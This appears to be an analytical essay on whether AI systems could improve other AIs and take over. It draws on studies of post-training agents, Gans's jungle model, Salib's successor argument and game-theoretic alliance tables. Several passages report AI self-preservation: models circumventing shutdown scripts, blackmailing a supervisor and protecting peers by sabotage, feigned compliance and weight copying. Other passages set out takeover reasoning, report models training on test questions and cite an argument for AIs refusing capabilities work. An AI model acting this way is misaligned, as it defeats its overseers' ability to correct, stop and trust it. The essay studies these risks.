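To see what holds these agents back, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, went through 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They separate an agent's strategy, such as whether it uses supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, from how well it carries the strategy out. Let *V** be the best score that any strategy could reach, *V**(*s*) the best score possible with the agent's first strategy *s*, and *V* the score it actually got. If the agent never changes strategy, its shortfall splits into two parts:

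V* − V = [V* − V*(s)] + [V*(s) − V]

The first bracket is the shortfall from choosing a poor strategy, and the second is the shortfall from carrying out the chosen strategy badly. Agents steadily reduced the second by fixing bugs, cleaning their data and adjusting their settings. They almost never tried to reduce the first, changing strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1%). The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. For example, Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small add-on.

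Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a logbook, a library of training advice and a second AI that reviewed its results. With this help, the share of the gap it closed between a small base model and the maker's version rose from 48.6% to 75.1%. But the agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. Once, after the logbook showed that progress had stopped, the agent wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it. More thinking didn't solve the problem either. On competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer.

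When a person told the agent halfway through to switch strategies, it could carry out the new one well, and it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued by itself from the same point. Since one instruction was enough, this weakness may be fairly easy to fix, perhaps by rewarding agents in training for reconsidering their strategy. Lim and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 because the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had been less reliable in preliminary runs, where their results varied widely or they trained on test questions.

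A better harness can supply some of the missing judgement without changing the agent's weights. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written workflow based on how experienced people plan, prepare data, train, evaluate and keep records. The workflow raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 23.21 to 26.94, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13 to 19.58. However, the parts of the workflow depended on one another. On one base model, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 without the workflow and 32.6 with it, but only 20.2 when the researchers removed only the part about training.

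People wrote this workflow, but a general system could presumably write others. If it gave them to customers, it would have trouble keeping the advantage to itself, because written instructions are about the easiest kind of improvement to copy.

### Teaching better habits

*AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one AI can change how another reasons. It starts from the problem that a correct result can hide bad habits. In its example, a teacher model fixes a program that sometimes freezes, then tests it five times with four processes running at once. That is enough to pass, but a more careful engineer would also try one, two and eight processes. A student model that learns from the teacher's demonstration learns to check too little.

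Chen and colleagues put an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in charge of the teaching. The agent reads the teacher's past work, looks for habits worth changing and writes short instructions, for example to check a claim against independent evidence. The teacher then repeats tasks following these instructions, and the agent picks 512 demonstrations for the student. After training and testing a student, the agent can revise the instructions and start again with a fresh copy of the student, for up to five rounds.

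The students, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, outscored students trained on 512 randomly chosen successes by the same teacher by 1.42 to 8.99 percentage points across command-line work, web search and software writing. In command-line work, training on the random successes raised the larger student's score only from 25.47% to 26.59%, while the agent's version reached 35.58%. The smallest gain could easily be chance, as results varied by three or four points between repeated tests. The agent also learned from several rounds of testing, which were not part of the training on random successes.

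The agent's choice of tasks doesn't explain the result, because students that learned from the teacher's ordinary work on the same tasks still scored 1.08 to 10.11 points lower. The students were tested without the instructions that had guided the teacher, so they had absorbed at least some of the habits. They learned better when the training examples kept those instructions, even though the tests left them out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a student learns a habit more easily when the examples state the rule behind it.

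This answers part of the sceptic's argument, because instructions of this kind helped in three quite different fields. It doesn't show that a habit learned in one field carries over to another, since each student was trained and tested in the same field.

Researchers at a Chinese university ran the experiment with an agent from OpenAI, a teacher model from DeepSeek and student models from Alibaba. One company's AI is therefore already improving how another company's AI works. But the researchers, who were customers, made the decision to do this, rather than the AI or its maker, and they kept the improved models.

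### Copying the skill of improving others

An AGI would have a lasting advantage if it were the only system that knew how to improve others. Gao and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could learn to improve other systems. They automatically turned published research into 281 training exercises, each with a dataset and a way to measure success. Stronger models worked through these exercises with extra guidance on avoiding common mistakes. The researchers kept the sessions in which the stronger model had worked sensibly and the model it trained had measurably improved.

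Training on the resulting 324 sessions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench. In the same setting, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80, GLM-5.2 29.52 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.36. The two-point difference from GPT-5.5 could be chance, so it is fair to conclude only that the Qwen model matched GPT-5.5 on this one task. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 7.72 to 16.46.

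Much of the small model's gain was in reliability. Before the training, it completed at least one valid training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations, and afterwards it did so in all of them. Careful selection of the sessions also mattered. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where 100 means matching the makers, the model scored 53.29 when the researchers checked both the agents' behaviour and the results. It scored 30.66 when they checked just the behaviour, and 26.13 when they checked just the results.

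The skill was also cheap to copy. In a sample, 56% of the sessions passed the filters, so getting 324 good sessions would take about 580 attempts of at most five hours each, or up to 2,900 GPU-hours. That would cost less than $9,000 at the H100 rental price Rank and colleagues give, about $3 an hour. This excludes the final training, the work of building the exercises and the fees for the stronger models, but it is still tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

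The student could not copy success that its teachers rarely had. The exercises included many hard mathematics problems, but the stronger models seldom produced a measurable improvement on them, so the filters removed most of those sessions. The student made no gain in competition mathematics on the shorter benchmark. A follower that learns this way can catch up on whatever the leader already does well, but it has to discover the rest for itself. Gao and colleagues also did not have their model train its own successor, so they have shown that the skill can spread to other models, but not that it can compound over successive generations.

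### Distillation as a route to catching up

Companies already worry that competitors learn from their models in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look serious, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the competitors' models gained. But the worry is plausible, because a few hundred well-chosen sessions were enough to transfer a complicated skill in RSI-Dojo.

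Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection against copying. Many companies show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Gao and colleagues left even these summaries out of their training examples, so their student model learned from what the stronger models wrote and did.

A follower still needs things it can't get from a leader's answers, including a supply of good tasks. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that base models could learn from text already online, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and open-source code. Post-training uses up tasks instead of documents, and no comparable public stock of tasks exists. Companies make their own or buy them privately.

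Marin, a project that publishes all its methods and data, shows the effect of this secrecy. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Marin's latest model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, whose makers release the weights but not the full recipe. Feuer attributes the lag to the shortage of data and to immature public software for reinforcement learning. So secrecy seems to slow others down, at least when they have little money. Gao and colleagues automatically produced exercises from published papers, which suggests that AI could eventually fill part of the gap.

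Computing power is harder to replace. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most groups, as pretraining had become by early 2023. OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing much larger tests of how well AI agents develop models. One run of its post-training task takes 20,864 H100-hours, about 2,000 times the PostTrainBench budget. Agents that do well with one chip and ten hours may not do as well at that scale, and a follower with the right knowledge might not be able to afford the computing power to use it.

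### To share or to withhold

A general system that can improve other AIs, or the company that owns it, must decide whether to share its improvements. Sharing them brings income and the influence that comes from having others depend on it, but also strengthens possible rivals.

A simple example shows how the answer depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose that the leader does 10% of the world's AI work and everyone else does 90%, and that the improvement multiplies the output of whoever has it by *g*. If the leader keeps it, its share of the total becomes

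0.1g / (0.1g + 0.9)

If the leader sells the improvement to everybody, all output rises by the same factor, and the leader also receives a fraction of its buyers' extra output as payment. The table is based on the assumption that the leader can turn this payment into AI output of its own.

| Improvement | Leader's share if it withholds | If it sells for a tenth of the buyers' gain | If it sells for half of the buyers' gain |
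|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 times | 18.2% | 14.5% | 32.5% |
| 10 times | 52.6% | 18.1% | 50.5% |

The algebra shows that selling an improvement is better for the leader whenever it can charge a larger fraction of the buyers' gain than the share it would have had by withholding. For a 20% improvement it needs to charge only about 12%, so an AGI should normally sell, which would spread the insight through the population. For a tenfold improvement it would have to charge more than 53%, which few sellers could manage, so an AGI that wanted to dominate would keep the insight secret.

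Competition gives the leading AI company a reason to sell its improvements. If another company will offer much the same improvement in three months, the leader gains only three months' advantage by withholding its own, and may lose the customers for good. Most buyers aren't rivals anyway. A hospital with a better records assistant doesn't threaten an AI developer, so the leader loses almost nothing by selling to it. Selling is riskier when the buyer is another AI developer or might pass the improvement on to one.

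### Selling access while keeping the method

Leading companies already take a middle course by selling access to their models while keeping their methods secret. They can also restrict what they sell. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added guardrails for public use.

Such restrictions can be narrow enough that a company loses little income. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI, which normally gave an older Claude model any question that Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a test of graduate-level science, where the guardrails often blocked answers, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic's aim was safety, but a company could use the same technique to protect its lead, by selling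 help with nearly everything except AI research.

A leader's refusal to help rivals improve their models would be hard to enforce. Cleaning a dataset, repairing a training program and reading a graph of results are ordinary programming jobs, and a rival could send them one at a time from many accounts. GPT-6 Astra's work for Chen and colleagues shows how much a rented model can do for someone else's model when nothing prevents it. A leader could refuse more kinds of work, but that would turn away many harmless customers.

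A stricter arrangement would be to sell the improvement as a service. The customer would hand over its data and get a specialised system that runs only on the seller's computers, so the customer would never see the weights or the training method. It could still copy the system's answers, but only for its own narrow task, and the seller could watch for unusual use. Customers would depend on the seller for every answer, and a dishonest seller could build in traits that they had no way to notice. The seller would also have to keep a growing number of capable systems obedient.

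## Could a general system control the specialists it builds?

A general system that builds specialists faces the control problem, just as people who build AI do. It must get each new system to act in its interest, even though that system may become more powerful than its maker and have different aims. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues that this problem might stop an AGI from taking over the world, because it couldn't trust the specialists it would need.

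### Taking from the weak

The argument starts from the jungle economy, a model the economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 2007. Agents in this model don't trade. Each has a strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns without losing anything itself. The weak can't form alliances. Human strengths run from 0 to 1.

Gans puts an AI into this jungle whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example borrowed from Bostrom. If the AI were stronger than every human and had a use for every resource, it would take everything. But a newly built AI has no strength and owns nothing, and becoming stronger uses up resources. Let f(s) be the amount owned by people of strength s, and c(y) the cost of reaching strength y. The AI chooses y to make

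∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

as large as possible. The integral is everything owned by people weaker than y, so the whole expression is what the AI takes minus what it spends on becoming strong enough to take it.

If resources are spread evenly and add up to 1, the integral is y. The table shows what the AI keeps when strength takes few resources to gain and when it takes many.

| Strength reached (y) | Kept if c(y) = y²/4 | Kept if c(y) = y² |
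|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

When gaining strength takes few resources, each small increase brings in at least twice what the AI spends on it, so the AI continues until it has taken everything and has 0.75 left after its spending. When gaining strength takes many resources, a further increase at y = 0.5 takes as much as it brings in. The AI stops there with 0.25 left, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. Whether a takeover is worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly the resources needed for more strength increase, which nobody knows.

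The AI also has to make each increase using only the resources it has already taken, so the first step must require almost none. Philosophers usually suppose that the AI would persuade people to help it or trade services with them.

### The power specialist

So far the AI has become stronger just by spending resources. Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. Gans reasons, as Charles Babbage did in 1832, that division of labour works for thinking as well as for making things. A research specialist might discover how to turn wood into metal for paperclips, while a power specialist might learn how to seize buildings and strip out their metal.

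Under these assumptions, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

- The agent and the AI have different interests.
- The AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker own between them.
- The AI is stronger than the agent.

The paperclip AI would have the same problem with a power specialist that people would have with the paperclip AI. The specialist's goal is to get as much power as it can, so it would use every available resource for that, including whatever the paperclip AI owned. Forcing it to hand over any leftover resources wouldn't help, because there would be none. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it would do better to leave the specialist switched off. Proposition 3 in the paper gives the general result that no AI will switch on a power specialist unless it is one itself.

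The argument doesn't apply to research specialists, because they have no power of their own. The paperclip AI can withhold resources from any that misbehave. It also needn't worry that a research specialist will secretly build a power specialist, because the research specialist would lose its own resources too. The AI can therefore become very good at making paperclips, but it can't seize anything, so it has to trade for its materials.

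Gans's conclusion that the paperclip AI can't make people worse off goes too far, even if the proposition is right. A company that only trades can still bankrupt its competitors or drive up the price of electricity. The proposition is about taking by force, so an AGI would still be free to outcompete everyone by selling better services.

### Skill is not the same as desire

The proposition depends heavily on the idea that a power specialist wants only power. But an AI can be good at something without wanting it for its own sake. If the paperclip AI could build a specialist that was skilled at breaking into computers and also wanted paperclips, they would share a goal and there would be no control problem.

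Gans considers a specialist whose goal is to obtain resources and hand them over to the paperclip AI. Once it had done so, it would have no reason to exist and should switch itself off. But it could never be completely certain that it had enough power or wouldn't be needed again, so it might keep accumulating power, using resources the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't fully restore the proposition. In the case above where overpowering everybody takes only 0.25, if doubt led the specialist to use another 0.25 for security, 0.5 would remain for paperclips. That is probably much more than a new AI could earn by trading. However, the paperclip AI would have no way to enforce the handover, so the outcome would depend on whether the specialist had the aim its maker tried to give it.

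Research is also hard to separate from power. An AI that looks for flaws in software is doing research, and the flaws it finds are also ways into other people's computers. The paperclip AI could ask for a list of these flaws and use it without building a power specialist.

An AI also may not need to build separate specialists, since one general model can learn both accounting and computer security in the same training run. Gans admits that his paper can't settle whether an AI that retrains itself could ensure that the new version kept its old aims. If it could, Gans's simple jungle model would apply again, and the AI would take resources for as long as doing so benefited it.

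Retraining itself and copying its aims into a specialist both work only if the AI's aims survive training.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

The law professor Peter Salib thinks they probably wouldn't survive. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, regards the need for separate power specialists as a contestable assumption and makes a broader argument without it. People worry about AI because it is hard to give a capable system the right aims, and because almost any aim gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. An AI that builds a better AI should have the same worries. (When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, this is shorthand for acting as if it did.)

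An AI seems to have an advantage over people here, since it could copy the reward formula its developers used to train it. Salib gives two reasons why this might fail. If the formula rewards an AI for the paperclips it makes itself, copying the formula produces a competitor that wants to make its own. More fundamentally, an AI may not have learned to want what the formula rewards. An AI rewarded for bending wire into paperclips might come to value the bending itself. A successor trained with the same formula might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting, which the original would see as a waste of wire.

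Something like this has happened in a small experiment. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys, where each chest used up one key. They then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless, because rewarding it for opening chests had also trained it to seek keys.

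An AI could try to avoid these difficulties by running more copies of itself, which would start with exactly the same aims. Salib replies that if those aims refer to the AI itself, each copy is also a rival, and that large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend. Salib considers moving to faster hardware safer, but says it might require building a chip factory, which people would notice. These replies seem weaker than the argument about training, because a copy needs no new factory, and whether it counts as a rival depends on what the AI takes "itself" to mean.

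Whether an AI would hold back also depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the right aims. Salib expects them in that order, because seeing the danger takes only some of the understanding needed for self-improvement, and because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable one with the aims its maker wants. If the abilities did arrive in that order, AI progress would level off at roughly human ability until somebody worked out how to align successors, at least if the AIs had any influence over the matter.

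If AIs learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, they would improve without a pause. Salib argues that this seemingly much more dangerous scenario would happen only if alignment were easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposing view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI would gain from a successor that shared its aims and lose from one that didn't, so its decision depends on how likely the successor is to share them.

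### No sign of refusal yet

So far, AI systems have shown no general reluctance to help build new models. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, which could hardly happen if current models widely refused to help. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The AI did so from a single request and then tried all kinds of improvements when asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI, so it posed no threat that might have given the AI a reason to refuse.

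Salib's argument is about AIs that pursue their own aims over long periods, which present models may not do. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges AIs to refuse because each model is only building its replacement, but concedes that current systems have too little independence for this to matter much. Companies can also retrain or punish a model that refuses. They will keep and sell the models that comply, so even a sound argument for refusing might never affect how models behave.

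One commenter on the post recalls a tabletop exercise in which people playing AIs refused to self-improve because they didn't expect to control the superintelligences that would result. The exercise shows only that this reasoning occurs to people in that role.

### Do models pass on their aims?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on how a model's idea of itself affects the successor it would build. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify "I" with either their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal, or their preferences. The training examples contained no wishes or value judgments. They then presented a scenario in which the model has built a more capable successor for its operator, is about to be retired, and must choose how to set the successor up.

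| What the model identifies with | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models without added training almost always left decisions about the successor to the operator. Models that identified with something a successor could inherit often made the successor a continuation of themselves. In another scenario, the models were preparing a successor's training data and could give extra weight to one idea of the self. They chose their own between 67% and 88% of the time, depending on the group.

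The unaltered models were less neutral when they could not defer. When asked whether a successor should share their preferences or have different ones, they chose shared preferences 98% of the time.

Hao and Ho also tested whether a model would accept being shut down and replaced. Models that identified with their goal agreed 95% of the time if the replacement was identical and 52% if it was unrelated. Those that identified with the running process agreed only 11% and 5% of the time in the same two cases. So a copy isn't necessarily a rival, although Salib's argument about self-referring aims tends to suggest that it is. A general system that identified with its goal might not object much to a stronger specialist with the same goal.

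These were multiple-choice answers to invented scenarios, and no model trained a real successor. They suggest what a model might try to do, not whether it would succeed. In AutoMaster, an AI teacher's working habits passed to its student, which is some evidence that it could succeed, although careful checking is a habit rather than an aim.

Traits can also pass from one model to another by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a model told to love an animal writes strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to favour the same animal. In one test, the share of the second model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only about 20% with a different system prompt (the standing instruction given before a conversation). The effect also disappeared when the researchers retrained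 all of the second model's weights instead of a small add-on. An AI trying to pass its aims to a specialist couldn't rely on such a fragile channel.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports more stability when a model revises itself. In 54 experiments, six models continued to state honesty, clarity and curiosity among their values, in some cases after more than 100 changes. None of the models adopted deceptive or harmful values. But stated values are easy to keep if little else changes, and a blind judge couldn't tell GPT-4o's later versions from the ones just before them. The experiments don't show whether the models' behaviour stayed the same, or whether their values would survive the kind of training that makes a model much more capable.

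### Checking a successor

A general system might be able to check a specialist more thoroughly than people can. It could run thousands of copies in simulated situations, work without a break, and understand systems built much like itself. It could also increase capability gradually. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI might begin with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, which it could still trust, and let that one build the next.

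A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* thinks an AI as good at research as the best people could control the specialists it builds fairly easily. The methods that produced the AI evidently produce minds like its own, so small variations on those methods should produce similar minds. Caution would slow the AI down, but the commenter guesses that a lead of a few months would be enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

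Errors build up over many small steps. If each new version kept 95% of its predecessor's aims, only 36% would remain after 20 versions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves that if an idealised agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, its alignment can get exponentially worse as it modifies itself. Merely lacking knowledge doesn't have this effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees the United States might give about its AI systems, also predicts that making a behaviour last through many generations will be harder than steering one system.

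A long chain of successors is therefore riskier than a single specialist. A general system that needs one program for breaking into networks can build it directly, test it, and delete it after use. It could also give each specialist only part of the job, so that none is stronger than its maker. The jungle model can't show how well this would work, because it doesn't allow weaker agents to combine.

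### What a rival changes

A general system that would otherwise wait might act if it expected a rival to go first. Conitzer analyses this kind of choice for two players deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage of r to both players.

If the damage adds up, starting is worth 1 − r to a player whatever the other does. When r is between ½ and 1, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players will start and end up worse off than if neither had. When r is above 1, neither has any reason to start.

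The result changes if the damage can happen only once, because either every such process is disastrous or none is. With r above 1, each player should hold back as long as the other does. But if the other has already started, refusing gives up the benefit without avoiding the danger. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable, where once one of them is lighting candles, the other might as well do the same.

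A power specialist that took everything from everyone would be a disaster of this second kind, at least in part, because it would leave nothing for another specialist to take. But if two players each built a specialist, one could turn out loyal and the other disloyal, and the loyal one might still protect its maker from the other.

A rival could make it worthwhile to build a specialist even if it is unlikely to be loyal. Suppose the paperclip AI has earned 0.3 of the world's resources by trading. A loyal power specialist would leave it with 0.75, as in the cheap case, and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. If the AI only wants to maximise its expected share, it should build the specialist when the chance of loyalty is above 0.3/0.75, or 40%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will build one and take everything if unopposed, and that two specialists would be equally likely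 to win. Waiting is then worth only 10% of 0.3, or 0.03, and building a specialist is worthwhile if the chance of loyalty is above about 7%.

Under Gans's assumptions, a power specialist would never be loyal to the AI that built it, so the AI has no reason to build one even when it faces a rival. If there is any real chance of loyalty, competition can lead even a quite cautious AI to build one.

AIs might avoid such a race by agreeing to hold back, and might even sabotage human research to stop people building something more capable. Salib suggests that they could show one another their code, which would make their promises easier to check than those between governments. But reading another AI's intentions from its code would require solving much of the problem that made successors untrustworthy.

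An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has even less reason to be cautious. In the example above, if waiting means being switched off and having its aims abandoned, the AI loses nothing by building the specialist, so any chance that the specialist is loyal makes building it worthwhile.

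## Would specialised systems resist, and could they?

An AGI that kept its own specialists obedient would still face the systems that other people had built. Some of those systems might have a reason to resist it but no means. Others might have no reason of their own, but their owners would have strong reason to resist. For example, a chess program has no preference about who controls the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner does.

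### Reasons to resist

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and its resources. An AI trying to cure a disease will fail if somebody switches it off or takes its computers away, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if nobody made survival one of its goals. On this view, capable specialised systems would resist a takeover for much the same reason that an AGI might attempt one.

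Drexler's bounded services are a counterexample to Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves, because they have no long-term plans that a shutdown would disrupt. The argument therefore applies more strongly to systems with longer-term aims. An agent that manages a pension fund for thirty years has much more reason to protect itself than a translation service does.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds another gap in the argument. An AI can have several aims at once, and surviving may help with some and conflict with others. If one of its aims is to respect people's wishes, a request to shut down counts against staying on. Whether it resists then depends on how much weight each aim has, and we can't work that out from Omohundro's argument.

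Thorstad makes a similar reply to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to stop anyone else from pressing it. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent that expects a better outcome from staying on will always try to stop others from pressing the button. Thorstad points out that if people urgently ask a system to stop, their request gives it some reason to think that continuing would do harm.

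This reply is about requests from people, so it helps an AGI much less. A well-behaved specialist could accept shutdown from its owner and still resist an AGI. A bank's fraud detector, for example, has no reason to let an outsider disable it when the bank wants it to keep running.

Some methods of making AI accept shutdown might also remove that resistance. Thorstad describes agents that collect coins in a simple game, where pressing a button makes the game longer. Ordinary training teaches an agent to press the button if the extra moves bring more coins. Another kind of training makes agents indifferent to the game's length, so they press it only about half the time. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes them less useful. It would also leave a specialist with no reason of its own to stop an AGI from switching it off.

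A system can resist without valuing its own survival. Security software, for example, blocks intruders because it was built to. Owners will pay for such software because they lose money, patients' records or military secrets if someone else takes control of their systems. They can also call the police, go to court or unplug the machine. States would probably defend the systems that run their armies and power grids even if those systems were indifferent to their own survival.

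Owners are less likely to resist when the AGI's maker offers to buy their systems. A company that would fight the theft of its specialised system may sell it for more than it expects to earn from it. The sale would benefit the company even if many such sales left one buyer in control of everything.

### Tests of shutdown and loyalty

Models sometimes avoid shutdown in tests. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time.

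An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, although it was still 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models also complied in another version, where they were told that a more capable system would replace them after their deletion. This suggests that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, not to survive.

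An earlier result is harder to explain as confusion about instructions. Claude 4 read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. We can't tell from one invented scenario how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Models also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model only about its past dealings with another model, and never asked it to protect that model. In some cases, all eight protected the other model anyway, by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to comply, or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. They protected even uncooperative models, but protected cooperative ones more often, with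 rates of up to 99%.

The reason is unclear. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the models are generally reluctant to harm other agents, or that they show "something resembling AI solidarity". A replication with five of the models found no significant difference when the other party was a human employee facing dismissal. This makes it less likely that the models are especially loyal to other AIs, and more likely that they tend to spare colleagues in general, perhaps because they learned to from human writing.

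None of these experiments tested a model against an AI that was trying to take it over. People planned the shutdown in all of them, so the behaviour they found could work for or against an AGI. If specialists protect whoever has cooperated with them, they might obstruct people's attempts to switch off an AGI they had worked with for a year.

### Ten specialists against one leader

Suppose a leader has strength 5, ten specialists have strength 1 each, and the stronger side always wins. If the specialists unite, they outweigh the leader by 10 to 5. But if the leader takes them on one at a time and gains the strength of each one it absorbs, then after three it has strength 8 and the remaining specialists have a combined strength of 7.

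The specialists' chances fall well before that. In the table, each remaining specialist decides independently whether to join an alliance, and the alliance wins if it is stronger than the leader.

| Already absorbed | Leader's strength | Specialists left | Number needed to win | Chance of winning if each joins with probability 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 38% | 85% | 99.8% |
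| 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9% | 46% | 95% |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 6% | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early warning is valuable because each absorption removes a member from the alliance and raises the number of members it needs to win. If each specialist has a 70% chance of joining, losing one cuts the chance of winning from 85% to 46%. The first absorption may also be the hardest to recognise, since it could look like an ordinary company buying a supplier.

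Commitment matters about as much, because every specialist benefits if the alliance wins but would prefer that the others do the fighting. It would help to have an agreement that takes effect automatically, such as one under which all members cut off an attacker's accounts and computing power as soon as it seizes any member. Once the alliance has lost one member, raising the chance that each remaining member acts from 70% to 90% doubles the alliance's chance of winning.

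The leader can also win without absorbing any specialists, by making separate deals with them. If six stay out of the fight, the other four are too weak to beat it. Suppose each specialist would lose 0.2 of its strength by fighting, and the leader offers to leave alone any that stay out. A specialist that believes the offer does better by accepting, whatever the others do. But once the leader has beaten the four that fought, nothing forces it to keep its promise to the six. A specialist that foresees this should refuse, although refusing helps only if enough others refuse too.

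An alliance may also be weaker than the sum of its members. If disagreements and incompatible software wasted 40% of their strength, ten specialists of strength 1 each would have a combined strength of 6, against the leader's 5. If they lost one specialist to the leader, they would be behind, 5.4 to 6.

Millidge expects alliances to stop a leader in most cases. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead can usually expand faster than everyone else, but human opponents notice and ally against them. He concedes that real states have been worse at this, because messages travelled slowly and rulers cared about more than their relative power. AIs, by contrast, could communicate almost instantly. He thinks the likely result is a few AIs of different strengths, in blocs that balance one another.

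His argument works only if the leader grows slowly enough for the others to organise. If the leader's strength doubled every month and the specialists' every year, their 10 to 5 advantage would disappear in about 33 days. They would have much more time if the leader had to wait months to train each new model. Wu adds that a leader may not know about competitors that are developing in secret, so it can't be sure of defeating every possible member of an alliance one by one.

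Gans's jungle model rules out alliances, so an AI that would take everything there might still lose badly to a population that could organise.

### Bargains among the strong

Strong AIs could also ally against weaker ones. Suppose the leader still has strength 5, but the other systems are now a rival with strength 4 and only six specialists with strength 1 each. The rival decides who wins, because it can join the specialists and beat the leader by 10 to 5, or join the leader and beat the specialists by 9 to 6.

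If the winners divide all 15 units of resources in proportion to their strength, the rival gets 4/10 of them, or 6 units, by siding with the specialists, and 4/9, or about 6.7 units, by siding with the leader. It gets more with the leader because that side has less total strength, so each member's share is larger. The six specialists could offer the rival a larger share, but they would have to agree on how much each would give up, and the leader could raise its own offer.

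Fighting also wastes resources, which gives the stronger side another reason to bargain. Two AIs that could predict the outcome of a war fairly accurately could agree to divide resources as the war would have, and avoid the damage. Millidge thinks the obvious bargain is to divide them in proportion to power. The two AIs might even merge by building a successor that gives weight to the aims of both. The merged system would be a singleton if nobody else could threaten it.

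People would be in the same position as the six specialists. If people could contribute little in a war, the strong AIs would lose little by excluding them from a peace agreement.

### Law and property among AIs

Hanson thinks shared law could protect the weak, whatever the AIs' aims. He compares choosing which AIs to build to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree will want low prices and safety from theft, but needn't study the inhabitants' deepest values. AIs that trade would need a way to settle disputes among themselves. Hanson argues that if they used the same law with people, humans could live comfortably on their property in a world they no longer understood.

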